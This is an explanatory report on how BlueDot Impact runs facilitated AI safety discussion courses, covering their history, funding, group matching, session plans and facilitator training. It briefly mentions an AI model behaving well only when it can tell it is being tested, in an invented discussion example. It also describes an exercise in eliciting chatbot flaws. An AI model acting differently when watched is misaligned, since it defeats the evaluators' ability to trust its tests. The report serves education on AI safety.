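# BlueDot Impact's facilitated discussion groups for AI safety courses

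## Where the format came from and what the courses look like now

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that runs free online courses on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. AI safety is the attempt to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially catastrophic harm, and AI governance is the part of that work that concerns laws, policies and institutions. Participants read set texts, write short exercises, and then discuss the material on a video call in a small group, which BlueDot calls a cohort. A facilitator leads the group by asking questions and managing the time, and there is no lecturer. Many groups take the same course at once, and each run of the course is called a round. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, more than 10,000 people had taken the courses by late November 2026.

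### The Cambridge reading group

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was a reading group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. Newcomers could not follow the discussion and did not come back. Experienced members kept explaining the same basic ideas and learned little themselves. It was also unclear whether people needed to know machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data) before they came.

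Beginners who tried to learn alone did not do much better. The usual advice was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to talk to researchers. The forum's posts were in no order that a beginner could use, and beginners could not easily tell important posts from half-formed ones. Researchers spent hours explaining basics in private conversations, and people who feared looking foolish never asked for one.

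In November 2020, Richard Ngo and Dewi Erwan, who were both in Cambridge, discussed the problem. Ngo was a PhD student working on the foundations of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Erwan came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Hear This Idea's *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022) introduces him as a former executive director of Effective Altruism Cambridge. Ngo offered to write a curriculum, and Erwan organised groups around it. He modelled them on the movement's introductory fellowships, in which a small group works through a reading list over several weeks. The original aim was only to create an onboarding course for the reading group.

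A curriculum alone would have solved the problem of what order to read things in. The organisers also wanted groups because a weekly meeting gives people a reason to finish the reading, a facilitator can supply context that the texts leave out, and in most places a person worried about advanced AI knew nobody else who was. They based their belief that people learn better in groups on general opinion about online teaching, not on any comparison of their own.

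The pilot ran from January to March 2021. Ten leaders of local AI safety groups took part, split into two discussion groups of five. Ngo facilitated one, and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger facilitated the other. The pilot tested the curriculum and prepared the ten participants to facilitate later rounds.

When Erwan opened applications for a summer round, he expected about 50. About 260 people applied (published counts run from 230 to 268), perhaps partly because much of the world was under lockdown. The organisers accepted 168, as many suitable applicants as their 28 facilitators could take. Each week for seven weeks, participants read for about two hours and met for an hour and a half in groups of about five. Some groups replaced the last three weeks with readings on governance. Afterwards, participants could spend about ten hours over four weeks on their own project. Around 120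 participants came to at least three quarters of the discussions, and most of those who answered a survey thought the course was a far better use of their time than what they would otherwise have done.

Some researchers in the field were unenthusiastic about the course. They had taught themselves from the original papers and posts, and thought that serious people would go on doing so. The organisers agreed that anyone able to do this would probably make a good researcher, but said that even such a person would lose time assembling a reading list and might miss the most important work. Other critics feared that a popular course on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do) would inspire people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. The organisers answered that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety, and that everyone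 had heard of AGI anyway after the release of ChatGPT. Neither part of this answer is very strong, because applicants to a safety course have an obvious reason to say they are interested in safety, and ChatGPT appeared more than a year after the course first opened to the public.

### From a course to an organisation

The team behind the AGI safety course and a sister course on alternative proteins founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022 so that they could work only on courses, according to its founding announcement. They wanted more people working on the world's most pressing problems "in an informed way", and promised participants a chance to engage critically with the literature.

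BlueDot Impact later recalled that at the start of 2023 its courses were on a static web page, and staff did not know who had done the reading and had only patchy attendance records. Moving one participant to another group took five to ten minutes of manual work. By the end of the year BlueDot had built a site where participants ticked off their readings, a video tool that recorded attendance, and software that switched people between groups automatically. It had also added a course on AI governance and piloted one on pandemics with 100 professionals.

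The AI courses were first called AGI Safety Fundamentals and later AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF). They and Biosecurity Fundamentals had separate websites until BlueDot Impact moved everything to one site under its own name. BlueDot said it did this because many people took courses in both fields and a small technical team was maintaining several sites. The ownership did not change, so older references to AISF and newer ones to BlueDot are to the same organisation.

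By mid-2024 the courses had grown to twelve weeks, with eight weeks of reading, exercises and weekly sessions followed by four weeks on a project. In an appeal to donors that summer, BlueDot Impact described groups in which each student met five to eight others. It expected the cost per student to fall from £1,200 to £550 as it ran more courses.

### Why BlueDot shortened the courses

In an undated proposal, BlueDot Impact argued against the long format. At the time, the alignment and governance courses each lasted 13 weeks, including an icebreaker and five weeks of project work. The two courses shared almost two thirds of their content, so people who took both repeated much of it, and some complained. Applicants might wait three months for the next round and lose interest. The length of the courses also discouraged people from applying and made it more likely that a job or an emergency would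 interrupt their participation.

Most of these reasons concern recruiting and keeping participants. The complaint about repeated material is the main one that concerns what participants learn. The evidence on retention is also fairly weak. BlueDot Impact added an eighth session to the June 2024 alignment course, and 67% of participants attended session eight, compared with 71% in the March round. BlueDot suspected that the extra week caused the drop. It may have, but a difference of four percentage points between two rounds that also differed in other ways is not enough to show that.

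Advances in AI also prompted BlueDot Impact to change its courses. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and its scores surprised even specialists. BlueDot Impact concluded that its courses were not comprehensive enough for what was coming. It interviewed more than 50 experts and in 2025 announced new courses meant to prepare people for many kinds of defensive work, from treaty design to cybersecurity.

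The courses now look much like the earlier proposal. Students begin with a common course before specialised ones, and the project has become a separate course. The proposal would have made the introduction self-paced, with automatic grading and no facilitator, but BlueDot kept the discussion groups for its main introductory course and offers self-paced study only as a short primer for complete beginners.

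### The courses in late 2026

In November 2026 BlueDot Impact listed four online courses with discussion groups. Most people start with *AGI Strategy*, which covers the direction of AI development, what could go wrong and proposed responses. *Technical AI Safety* is for people who know some machine learning, and surveys research on aligning, testing and controlling AI models. *Frontier AI Governance* covers policy and institutions for the most capable systems. The fourth course is on biosecurity, and includes defence against biological attacks that AI makes easier.

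Participants can take the part-time version, with one unit a week, or the intensive version, with one unit a day. An early trial of the intensive version, *Intro to Transformative AI*, was a five-day course with 20 places.

| Course | People in a group | Live discussion | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI safety course, summer 2021 | about 5 | 7 sessions of 1.5 hours (10.5 hours) | about 14 hours |
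| AGI Strategy, 2026 | about 8 | 5 sessions of 2 hours (10 hours) | about 15 hours |
| Technical AI Safety, 2026 | about 8 | 6 sessions of 2 hours (12 hours) | 12 to 18 hours |
| Frontier AI Governance, 2026 | a "small cohort" | 6 sessions of 2 hours (12 hours) | 24 to 30 hours |

AGI Strategy is much shorter than the 2024 course, which ran for eight weeks at about five hours a week, followed by a project. It also takes less calendar time than the summer 2021 course, running for five weeks or five days instead of seven weeks, but the hours of reading and discussion have barely changed.

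Larger groups leave each person less time to talk. If everyone speaks equally, each person in a group of five has about 126 minutes of talking time over the 2021 course, compared with 75 minutes in a group of eight on AGI Strategy. This is a crude measure, since it ignores the facilitator's talking time and the extra time everyone gets when a session splits into pairs. Still, it suggests a real loss in a format that relies entirely on discussion.

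BlueDot's published reasons for the redesign cover length but not group size. A shortage of facilitators and falling attendance may explain the larger groups, though this is inference. Facilitators were scarce from the beginning, and larger groups need fewer of them per participant. A group that starts with eight people can also lose three and still hold a discussion. In the June 2024 round, uneven attendance left some groups so small that BlueDot disbanded them and moved the remaining members, which annoyed both participants and facilitators.

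The intensive version departs further from the earlier format than the change in size does. In early 2024 BlueDot defended part-time study by arguing that the most ambitious and skilled people already have demanding jobs. It now also offers a version for people who can free up a week, and tells applicants that both versions lead to the same outcome. It offers no data to support this, and participants who prepare for three hours and discuss for two every day have much less time to think between sessions than those who meet weekly.

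The content has also changed. Most weeks of the early 2022 curriculum covered technical alignment, such as how an AI system might acquire the wrong goals, how to train one on human feedback, and how to look inside a neural network. Participants finished with a project on a question of their choice. AGI Strategy leaves most of the technical detail to the specialised course and ends with a unit called "Start contributing", where participants write a personal action plan. Those who want to produce research or engineering work can apply afterwards for a 30-hour Technical AI Safety Project Sprint.

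### How many people, and whose money

BlueDot's published totals for its courses rose from 2,000 people by mid-2024 to 3,500 when it merged its websites, about 5,000 in mid-2025 and more than 10,000 in November 2026. On 4 December 2026, its page for AGI Strategy listed both "10,000+ alumni" and 12,000 people trained. The smaller number may be older.

These totals do not all count the same thing. Early in 2024, BlueDot wrote that over 2,000 people had *graduated* from its AI safety courses. The later figures are for people *trained*, in biosecurity as well as AI, and BlueDot publishes them without saying whether a person must finish a course to count. The definition could matter a lot, since in the summer of 2021, 168 people were accepted and about 120 attended regularly.

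BlueDot also reported in November 2026 that it had raised $71 million in all. It had 20 staff and planned to grow to 50 within a year. By then it had also awarded $12.6 million in grants to people changing careers or starting projects.

Most of BlueDot's money up to 2025 came from Open Philanthropy, which recommends grants on behalf of Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Longterm Wiki records that Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Good Ventures lists a first grant to BlueDot of $2,009,000 in June 2022. Open Philanthropy added £300,000 (about $389,000) in mid-2023. In August 2024 it announced about $4.98 million more over two years, but Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* lists the grant at $2,468,511 after a change in February 2025. Good Ventures recorded by far the largest grant, $25,649,888 over three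 years, later in 2025.

Together these come to about $30.5 million, roughly 90% of the $34 million BlueDot Impact had raised by late 2025. They do not include the $37 million that followed.

Open Philanthropy filed the later grants under capacity building for global catastrophic risks. This is field-building, which means increasing the number and ability of people in a field rather than doing the field's research. BlueDot now describes its mission as building "the workforce that protects humanity". Ngo's curriculum began as a way to help newcomers follow a conversation, whereas its successors are funded as field-building. The two aims are compatible, but a course can achieve one without the other.

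### Independent local versions

Anyone may run a version of these courses without asking permission. BlueDot Impact lets local groups copy and adapt its reading lists, exercises, discussion documents and facilitator training materials, provided they credit BlueDot and do not present the course as BlueDot's own. For example, a student society may advertise a course "based on" AGI Strategy, but may not announce a round of the BlueDot course or issue certificates in BlueDot's name.

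By 2024 BlueDot estimated that about 100 groups were doing this, including groups at Harvard, Oxford and Stanford, and that they had started without much encouragement. It told donors that local organisers used out-of-date curricula, ignored good teaching practice and spent hundreds of hours on administration that software could do. It planned to open its own platform to them in 2025. According to its current guidance, BlueDot publishes most of the software for groups to install themselves but does not host it for them.

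One such course, AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course*, is under way. It follows BlueDot's five units and meets in person on Monday evenings from 23 November to 21 December 2026, with one facilitator and 10 to 12 people. Sessions last three hours instead of two and are held in English or French, as the group prefers. Many of the readings date from 2026, but they also include Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like", a 2019 essay on how humans could lose control of AI, which was already in Ngo's curriculum. The organisers tell applicants that the course is "not an official BlueDot cohort".

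## How a group is formed and what happens in a session

### Forming the groups

In summer 2021 the organisers ranked the people they had accepted by how much they knew about AI safety and machine learning, and by how far along they were in their careers. They put people of similar rank into blocks of 15, added three facilitators of about the same level, and asked each block when its members were free. An algorithm then looked for three weekly times that would split the block into three groups of five. The online availability form caused a lot of trouble. People in India could see only one hour of each day, and others thought the form was asking only about the first week.

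The ranking was meant to give the people in a group enough shared background to follow one another. Without it, a group could easily have the same problem as the Cambridge reading group. A few participants still held back because others in their group knew more or were more senior.

Some groups thrived, but a few shrank until nobody was left. The organisers blamed uneven facilitation, poor matching and constant rescheduling in groups that spanned distant time zones. A participant who could not attend a session had to miss it, ask an organiser for a place in another group, or persuade the whole group to reschedule. For later rounds, the organisers planned to let people join another group for a week and to offer new groups to anyone left in a very small one.

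Once BlueDot had built this option, participants made 1,052 requests to switch groups in a single round, according to *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* by BlueDot's Adam Jones (2024). Software handled most of them, but staff had to handle about 160 (15%) by hand. These usually came from people who could not attend any session the software offered, so staff had to put them in a group that was already full or at the wrong level. BlueDot aimed for at most eight or nine people in a group and disbanded groups that became too small.

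Switching groups keeps a person on the course, but their old group loses a member and their new group has to adjust to someone it doesn't know. In BlueDot Impact's interviews with participants from the June 2024 round, some who had switched said they felt welcome and liked getting straight to work. Others felt less connected to the new group and were more hesitant to offer answers. One participant in the March round recalled only two or three regulars in their group. Jones thought BlueDot had the balance between flexibility and stability about right.

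There is some evidence that breaking up groups does harm. In the round that began in March 2024, BlueDot put everyone into new groups for the project phase so that people with similar projects could help each other. Attendance fell from 74% at the last discussion session (71% by a later BlueDot count) to 54% at the first project session, and several facilitators blamed the reshuffle. BlueDot kept groups together for the June round (BlueDot Impact, 2024), and the share of participants who completed a project rose from 36% to 50%. But BlueDot also published example projects and planned writing templates for that round, so keeping groups together may explain only part of the increase.

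Today, people who apply for AGI Strategy list the hours they are free, and BlueDot Impact tries to find them a group that fits their schedule. The 2024 software also matched people by experience, but the current course page mentions only schedules. Recent groups have included engineers, lawyers, teachers and community organisers. If BlueDot no longer sorts by experience, groups may be much more mixed than in 2021. That should matter less on AGI Strategy than on Ngo's curriculum, because the new course leaves out most of the technical detail.

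### Reading and writing before the call

Participants on the part-time version of AGI Strategy read and write for about three hours before each weekly call. BlueDot's staff decide what participants should learn from a session, then look for texts or videos that teach it and design exercises and activities to go with them. According to Jones, this took more staff time than any other task in the March 2024 round, partly because good introductions were scarce. Staff could not find one on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check directly), so they wrote their own. Participants later called BlueDot's own explainers some of the best readings on the course.

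Participants can rate each reading out of five. Required readings in March 2024 averaged 4.35 over 6,118 ratings, and videos did slightly better than texts. In *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) noted that almost all the very low ratings came from people who found a text too easy or too hard, in about equal numbers. He concluded that the level was right, but one would expect the same pattern if the groups were badly mixed, with the same text too easy for some members and too hard for others. Few participants read beyond the required list, and an optional text rarely had more than 20 readers.

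The exercises were much less popular at first. In 2021 they were mostly questions to think about during or after the reading, and participants gave them 5.74 out of 10, the lowest score for any part of the course. Readings scored 7.48 and discussions 7.80. Many people skipped the exercises because facilitators never asked about them.

To solve this, BlueDot built the session around the exercise. Before the second session of the March 2024 course, for example, each participant researched a case in which an AI system did something its makers had not intended. In the session they had to teach that case to someone else, which they could not do if they had skipped the exercise. Participants told BlueDot that this made them feel accountable for doing the work.

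The activity also made participants depend on one another. One person disliked it because others had barely researched their cases or had picked the same one. This problem can also arise on the newer courses, which sometimes offer a choice of topics. In an earlier version of AGI Strategy, BlueDot Impact assigned everyone an hour and a half of work on threats from AI, then offered a choice of four topics, including catastrophic pandemics and the concentration of power, each taking 45 to 85 minutes. In an undated guide, a facilitator on BlueDot Impact's biosecurity course recommends that the group divide up such options at the end of the previous session.

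The format relies on busy people finding time to prepare. *Breaking Down Barriers in Blended Learning*, from Singapore's Civil Service College, describes a similar arrangement for public servants, who study videos and articles first and then discuss them in class. The college warns that this is not straightforward with adult learners, even though it lets them study at their own pace.

### The live session

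BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* sets out every session of the March 2024 alignment course, minute by minute. The course began with an icebreaker meeting, and the regular sessions that followed lasted an hour and 50 minutes each. Participants met on Zoom and typed their answers into a shared Google document, which had a table for each activity.

Sessions usually opened with questions about the reading. Participants spent five minutes writing down whatever still confused or interested them, two minutes reading each other's entries, and eight minutes discussing the main themes, or 12 in the more technical weeks.

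The next activity in the first session was a think-pair-share exercise. Participants had each researched a serious software failure beforehand. Their prompt was to consider what similar failures would mean in a world where AI systems had taken most jobs or governments relied on them for most decisions. They wrote alone for five minutes, discussed in pairs for nine and as a whole group for 12, then spent three minutes writing down one thing they had learned.

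Working in pairs gives each person more time to talk. In a group of eight where everyone speaks equally, each person gets four and a half minutes during nine minutes in pairs, but only a minute and a half during twelve minutes in the whole group. The writing lets slower or shyer people prepare something before anyone else speaks.

The second half of the first session was a role-play in which a fictional company, Agentia AI, was about to release a system that could do many remote jobs, and only the group knew. Participants thought alone for eight minutes and then had 12 minutes to agree on a plan. The facilitator then revealed that the warning had come too late and that North Korea had stolen the model. The group then had to advise world leaders.

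In the second session, participants voted instinctively on six contested statements, such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs" and a prediction that transformative AI would arrive within 15 years. Each pair then looked for statements they had voted differently on and tried to work out which underlying beliefs explained the difference. For example, two people may disagree about whether good AIs will protect us because they disagree about whether attack is easier than defence. Afterwards everyone wrote down a takeaway, and one of the prompts was whether they had changed their minds. A later session used the same method on policy proposals, including a ban on US private entities training models 100 times larger than GPT-4.

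The second session ended with the case studies. One person in each pair taught their case for seven minutes without looking at their notes, while the other asked questions. Then they swapped. The rule against notes is based on the testing effect, the finding that people remember something better after recalling it than after rereading it. When the whole group met again, two to four people each explained the case their partner had taught them. They had to say what the system was supposed to do, what it did, and whether the makers had specified the wrong goal (outer misalignment) or the system had learned a different goal from the one they specified (inner misalignment). Their partner then said whether the summary was accurate.

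This is a clever way to expose misunderstandings, but it misses many. In a group of eight, each person learns one new case, so the whole group never hears at least half of the summaries. The person who judges a summary also taught the case, and may have misunderstood it. The facilitator can correct only the mistakes they hear.

| Second session, March 2024 | Minutes alone | Minutes in pairs | Minutes as a whole group |
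|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Voting on statements | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| Teaching case studies | 0 | 14 | 21 |
| Wrap-up | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 24 | 49 |

In a group of eight, each person had about 12 minutes to talk in the pair work and six in the whole-group discussion, even though the pair work took half as long.

Working in pairs was less useful for difficult technical material. In the session on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, participants summarised a paper from memory and then answered questions about it in pairs. Some of the people BlueDot interviewed from the June round said such conversations helped little when neither person knew the answer. BlueDot had anticipated this and told facilitators to move between the pairs, but a facilitator with four pairs and nine minutes has about two minutes for each. Activities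 with real models worked better. In one, participants had seven minutes to make a chatbot show a known flaw, such as stating false information as fact.

At the end of regular sessions, participants spent five minutes writing down what they had learned, what they intended to do about it and what they thought of the session, then had a short group discussion.

### What BlueDot changed after the March 2024 round

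Jones reviewed recordings and written feedback from the round and found that participants agreed too much when they voted. BlueDot tried more controversial statements, and he thought they could be even more controversial. Bland wording may explain part of the agreement, but people who apply to a course on AI alignment have probably also read similar things and share some assumptions, which rewording the statements would not change.

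Small groups wanted more time discussing together and large groups wanted more time in pairs, so BlueDot told facilitators to adjust the timings. It also cut some activities because a few participants felt rushed. Jones found that people had more productive discussions when asked how they would improve a proposal than when asked only why it might fail or whether it was any good. BlueDot rewrote prompts during the course and gave facilitators extra guidance on asking questions. It also made the Agentia scenario more realistic after some participants found it hard to believe.

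More recent sessions seem to follow a similar pattern. In the biosecurity facilitator's guide, participants write down what they learned and their open questions before the call, so the group can start by commenting on them. They still explain their chosen topics to each other in pairs. Participants with only basic preparation are expected to use notes for this, which loses some of the benefit of recalling the material from memory.

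### Comparison with lectures

BlueDot's format is active learning, in which learners write, explain, solve or argue during class instead of mainly listening. *Active Learning Increases Student Performance in Science, Engineering, and Mathematics* (Freeman et al., 2014) combined 225 studies comparing active learning with lecturing in undergraduate courses. Students in classes with active learning scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on exams and similar tests, which would move an average student to about the 68th percentile of a lectured class. About 22% of them failed, compared with 34% of students in traditional lectures. The benefit was largest in classes of 50 or fewer.

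A newer meta-analysis covers subjects closer to AI governance. *Effect of Active Learning Versus Traditional Lecturing on the Learning Achievement of College Students in Humanities and Social Sciences* (Kozanitis and Nenciovici, 2023) combined 104 studies and found a gain of 0.49 standard deviations from active learning, almost the same as in the sciences.

*Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning in Response to Being Actively Engaged in the Classroom* (Deslauriers et al., 2019) reports a better-controlled experiment with 149 physics students at Harvard. The researchers randomly assigned students to a polished lecture or an active class on the same material, then swapped the groups for a second topic. Students in the active classes scored nearly half a standard deviation higher on a test but felt they had learned less.

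This result makes it hard to judge from participants' ratings how much a BlueDot session taught them, since people may learn more while feeling that they have learned less.

I would be cautious about applying any of these numbers to BlueDot.

Students in physics or history study to pass exams with answers that a marker can check. BlueDot's participants are mostly adults who take no exam, and many of their questions have no agreed answer. The research is most relevant to the parts of the course that have right and wrong answers, such as how people train a model on human feedback. It is much less relevant to whether a group that argues over when transformative AI will arrive ends up with better-founded views.

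The teacher's role also differs. In the Harvard active classes, students tried a problem in small groups and then the instructor explained the full solution. BlueDot's facilitators may correct mistakes, but the plans set aside little time for anyone to explain the right answer. BlueDot participants therefore get the struggle that seems to help students learn, but only part of the explanation that Harvard students got afterward.

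Another advantage of groups over recorded lectures may be that people turn up. Jones compared the 74% who attended the last discussion session with completion rates of 2% to 15% for eight-week online courses. The comparison favours BlueDot, because BlueDot selects its participants while many online courses let anyone enrol. Still, most of the people BlueDot interviewed said that learning in a group helped keep them going. In the survey after the March course, half of the responses listed group discussions among the most valuable parts, though more (63%) listed the readings and exercises, which people can use without a group.

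### Two other ways to teach the subject

Student groups at Harvard and MIT adapted Ngo's curriculum so that nobody had to prepare. Participants met for two hours a week for eight weeks, read a short text in silence, discussed it, and moved on to the next. The organisers printed the texts, most of which took under 20 minutes to read. Harvard's group had tried reading at home in spring 2022, and two organisers thought people understood more and had livelier discussions when they read in the room. They suspected people had been rushing the reading just before meetings.

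Participants rated the programme 8.6 out of 10. Their average interest in an AI safety career rose from 4.7 out of 10 at the start to 7.4 at the end. But about 40% of participants dropped out, and only about 45% answered the first survey and 65% the second, so the rise partly reflects who stayed and replied. The summer 2021 course, in which participants read at home, scored 8.5 on a slightly different question, so the ratings give no reason to prefer either format.

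Reading in the room solves the problem of unprepared participants but leaves less total time for reading and discussion. Eight two-hour meetings give 16 hours, compared with about 25 on AGI Strategy. Slow readers also took about one and a half times as long as fast ones, so the fast readers had to wait. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) still uses the method and assigns no work outside its weekly meetings. Harvard's group used it for in-person groups in summer 2025 but had its online groups read beforehand. BlueDot's groups meet online, where silent reading would use up limited call time.

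Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, teaches AI safety mainly through lectures, some of them given by researchers from Anthropic and other organisations. According to *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, which he wrote partway through the semester, his course also uses a good deal of active learning. Students comment on the readings online before class, which shows him what confuses them. At each lecture a group of students presents a small experiment, including failed attempts, and in one class students wrote their own specifications for how a model should behave.

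Barak can explain a difficult idea to the whole class and answer questions from expert knowledge, which a pair of beginners on Zoom cannot do. But he also reports that a group exercise overran and pushed an experiment into the next lecture, and he worries that students learn less when the material is philosophical and they get too little hands-on work. His account contains no test results, and his students take the course as part of a Harvard degree. Still, it suggests that BlueDot could keep its groups and try adding a short expert explanation after participants have attempted a hard technical question themselves.

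## How facilitators are chosen and trained, and the norms they set

BlueDot requires facilitators to know the subject when they apply, and it trains them to lead discussions. It has done this since 2021, though it now requires much more knowledge.

### Who gets the job

Many of the 28 facilitators in summer 2021 were not far ahead of their groups. The organisers rated 11 of them at about the level of a computer science undergraduate, and only four had a PhD in machine learning or worked in it professionally. The 15 who answered a survey had read about two thirds of the required texts before the course began. Participants still rated their facilitators 8.41 out of 10, higher than the readings or the discussions.

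For the twelve-week courses, BlueDot Impact required facilitators to know the curriculum, speak fluent English and have worked in a relevant area such as machine learning research or public policy. Knowing the field beyond the curriculum was an advantage, but BlueDot Impact's *Apply to facilitate a course* now lists it as a core requirement, along with experience of research, governance or field-building.

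In *Facilitator*, an advertisement for the role, BlueDot Impact says it wants "masters of the Socratic method", who teach by asking questions that make others examine their own reasoning. It turns away anyone who prefers to lecture. The job has also grown to include talent scouting. Facilitators must spot promising participants, mentor them individually and help them find opportunities after the course. BlueDot pays separately for the mentoring.

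Applicants for one version of the role, advertised in early 2025, filled in a short form and then had a half-hour interview. BlueDot Impact's *Teaching Fellow, AI Alignment* describes the interview as a practice session that the applicant leads while the interviewers play participants. This is a sensible test because a form can show what applicants know about AI but not whether they can let others talk.

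It is less clear that expert facilitators help people learn more. *The Impact of Tutor Expertise on the Students' Scores in Active Learning* (Mlika, Zorgati and Mezni, 2022) combined comparisons covering 3,169 students, many of them in medicine, who had learned in small groups. Students with non-expert tutors scored slightly higher on average, but this average means little because the studies defined expertise in incompatible ways, including subject knowledge, empathy with students and even lenient marking. Most of the comparisons found no significant difference, and five of the six that did favoured the experts.

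Two of the trials are closer to BlueDot's situation. In one, medical students taught by a practising psychiatrist did better on a test than those taught by a psychologist with no clinical training in the topic. There was only one tutor of each kind, so the psychiatrist may have been the better teacher. In the other, 208 first-year students understood statistics better when their tutors gave them direct guidance. All of those tutors knew the subject, so the trial is stronger evidence for letting experts explain things than for hiring experts only to ask questions.

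### Pay and cost per participant

Under the terms for the twelve-week courses, which were still online in 2025, a facilitator earned £80 for each discussion or training unit and £60 for the icebreaker and each project week. This came to £1,180 for a first group and £940 for each further group, because further groups needed no extra training. For a group of six, the facilitator's pay was about £197 per participant in a first group and £157 in a further one.

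These figures exclude BlueDot's staff and other costs. Facilitators would have accounted for about a sixth of the £1,200 BlueDot spent per student in mid-2024, and about a third of the £550 it hoped to reach.

BlueDot now pays $250 a session for a first group and $150 for each further group. The older rate of £80 was worth a little over $100, so pay per session for a first group has more than doubled. The cost per participant has still fallen, because the courses have fewer sessions and the groups are larger.

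| Course | People assumed in a group | Cost per participant, first group | Cost per participant, further group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-week course, rates online in 2025 | 6 | £197 (about $255) | £157 (about $205) |
| AGI Strategy, 2026 | 8 | $156 | $94 |
| Technical AI Safety, 2026 | 8 | $188 | $113 |

BlueDot calculates facilitators' current pay as $50 an hour, based on three hours of preparation and two of discussion. It also lets people lead official groups in their own cities for the same pay. BlueDot Impact (2026) limits this role to past facilitators and people who know the field deeply, and participants in these groups must pass its usual application review.

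### Training

In 2021 facilitators could attend a one-hour workshop, where they discussed good practice and role-played leading a difficult discussion. In January and February 2023 Alexander Saeri and Michael Noetel, two academics with long experience of teaching and facilitation, designed a longer programme with BlueDot. It had two 90-minute online sessions a week apart, with an hour or two of preparatory reading or written exercises. BlueDot later extended this to two hours of independent study and a two-hour discussion each week for two weeks.

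BlueDot also has an online course, *Facilitator Training*, which it says teaches both theory and practical skills. One unit, *Facilitating Sessions*, assigns 45 minutes of material, including a facilitator's handbook and a guide to questioning techniques for teachers. Optional resources cover challenging behaviour and the difference between an instructor and a facilitator. BlueDot does not run the course for independent local groups, so they have to arrange their own practice.

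*What we learned from training EA community members in facilitation skills* describes a course that Saeri and Noetel adapted from their BlueDot sessions for people who organise effective altruism groups and events in Australia and New Zealand. Participants took turns leading a discussion, and then everyone gave feedback. In one 40-minute exercise, one person led the group in criticising a learning activity for 15 minutes, and then another led them in redesigning it.

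The course also taught a cycle called APPLES, which the two had adapted from a 2020 book, *Mastering Facilitation*. The facilitator asks a question, pauses, picks someone to answer, listens, elaborates on the answer and summarises what people have said. The facilitator keeps asking what the group is trying to achieve at that moment, because the purpose determines which question to ask and whether to pick anyone.

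Here is an invented example. A group has read about the safety tests that companies run before releasing an AI model. The facilitator asks, "How could a model pass every test and still be dangerous?" and waits 15 seconds. She then picks Amara, who has not spoken yet. Amara answers that the model might behave well only because it can tell it is being tested. The facilitator hears her out, then elaborates: "So we only see how it behaves when it thinks we're watching. Does that worry apply to today's models, or only to more capable ones?" Amara isn't sure. Ben says the testers might also overlook a dangerous use. The facilitator summarises both concerns and starts the cycle again with a new question: "Amara is worried that the model might hide dangerous behaviour, and Ben is worried that the testers might not check for it. What evidence would tell us which problem is bigger?"

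The pause gives slower or less confident people time to think, and picking someone stops the quickest speaker from answering every time. Elaborating and summarising are riskier. In the example, the facilitator chose which part of Amara's answer to pursue, and a careless summary could have made her sound more certain than she was.

### How well the training works

Saeri and Noetel invited 11 people to the adapted course. Nine completed a survey beforehand and seven afterwards. Average confidence in their facilitation rose by 0.5 on a five-point scale. It rose most for managing participants and least for asking questions, the skill BlueDot stresses in its current advertisement. The typical participant rated the training "very helpful", and five of the seven gave it nine or ten out of ten when asked whether they would recommend it.

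The rise in confidence may partly reflect who answered. If the seven were among the original nine, the two missing people would need to have started 1.75 points below the average to account for the whole rise. That is a large gap on a five-point scale, so the training probably made some people more confident, but it's impossible to tell how much with so few people and no comparison group.

Confidence is also a poor measure of skill. One participant wrote that the course took something they had thought was easy and "proved to me just how much I had to learn". Such a person might rate themselves lower after good training. Three months later, participants reported listening more actively, checking that they had understood others and getting more people to join in, but most saw little or no change in their wider community. The evaluation relied on facilitators' self-reports, so it cannot show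 whether the people in their groups learned more.

Saeri and Noetel doubted that their model would scale. Some participants had most valued feeling safe to fail, hear criticism and try again, and the two trainers suspected that this atmosphere depended on choosing the participants and leaders carefully. Facilitators cannot get that atmosphere from online readings, although any number of them can do the readings.

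### Rules for the group

Groups set some of their own rules. At the icebreaker meeting of the March 2024 alignment course, BlueDot Impact had members discuss their motivations and goals and develop "shared expectations for future sessions".

Facilitators can also suggest rules. Chris, a doctor who wrote the biosecurity facilitator's guide, starts with a set of defaults and tells the group that they can change any that don't work. Cameras stay on. Microphones also stay on unless there is background noise or an echo, because people respond faster when they don't have to unmute. Participants raise a virtual hand to speak, but Chris sometimes calls first on someone who has not yet spoken.

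When someone has talked for a minute or two, Chris raises a hand to signal that they should finish within two sentences or 30 seconds. If they carry on, Chris summarises their point and passes to the next person. Chris explains this in the first session, so nobody should take the interruption personally.

Chris used to let unprepared participants listen in silence, but found that they still disrupted the session and often came unprepared again. In the guide, which BlueDot Impact published on its blog, Chris now recommends asking them to reschedule and to send a message about what got in the way. This is fair to those who did the reading, but it shrinks groups that are already small. It also excludes people who gave up on a text because they found it too hard, who may need the discussion most.

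BlueDot's older attendance policy required all participants to prepare, arrive on time and take an active part. Those who did not could receive a written warning and, in very rare cases, lose their place.

### Honest disagreement

In the code of conduct in its *Policies*, BlueDot Impact tells participants that disagreements "help us find the truth". It asks them to make clear how uncertain they are, give the true reasons for their beliefs and be willing to change their minds. This is much the same as what people in effective altruism often call "truth-seeking", though BlueDot does not use that term in its code of conduct or its description of facilitator training.

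A rule about being willing to change one's mind is hard to enforce. BlueDot's voting exercise does more to encourage this, because people have to commit to a view, look for the belief behind a disagreement and record any change of mind.

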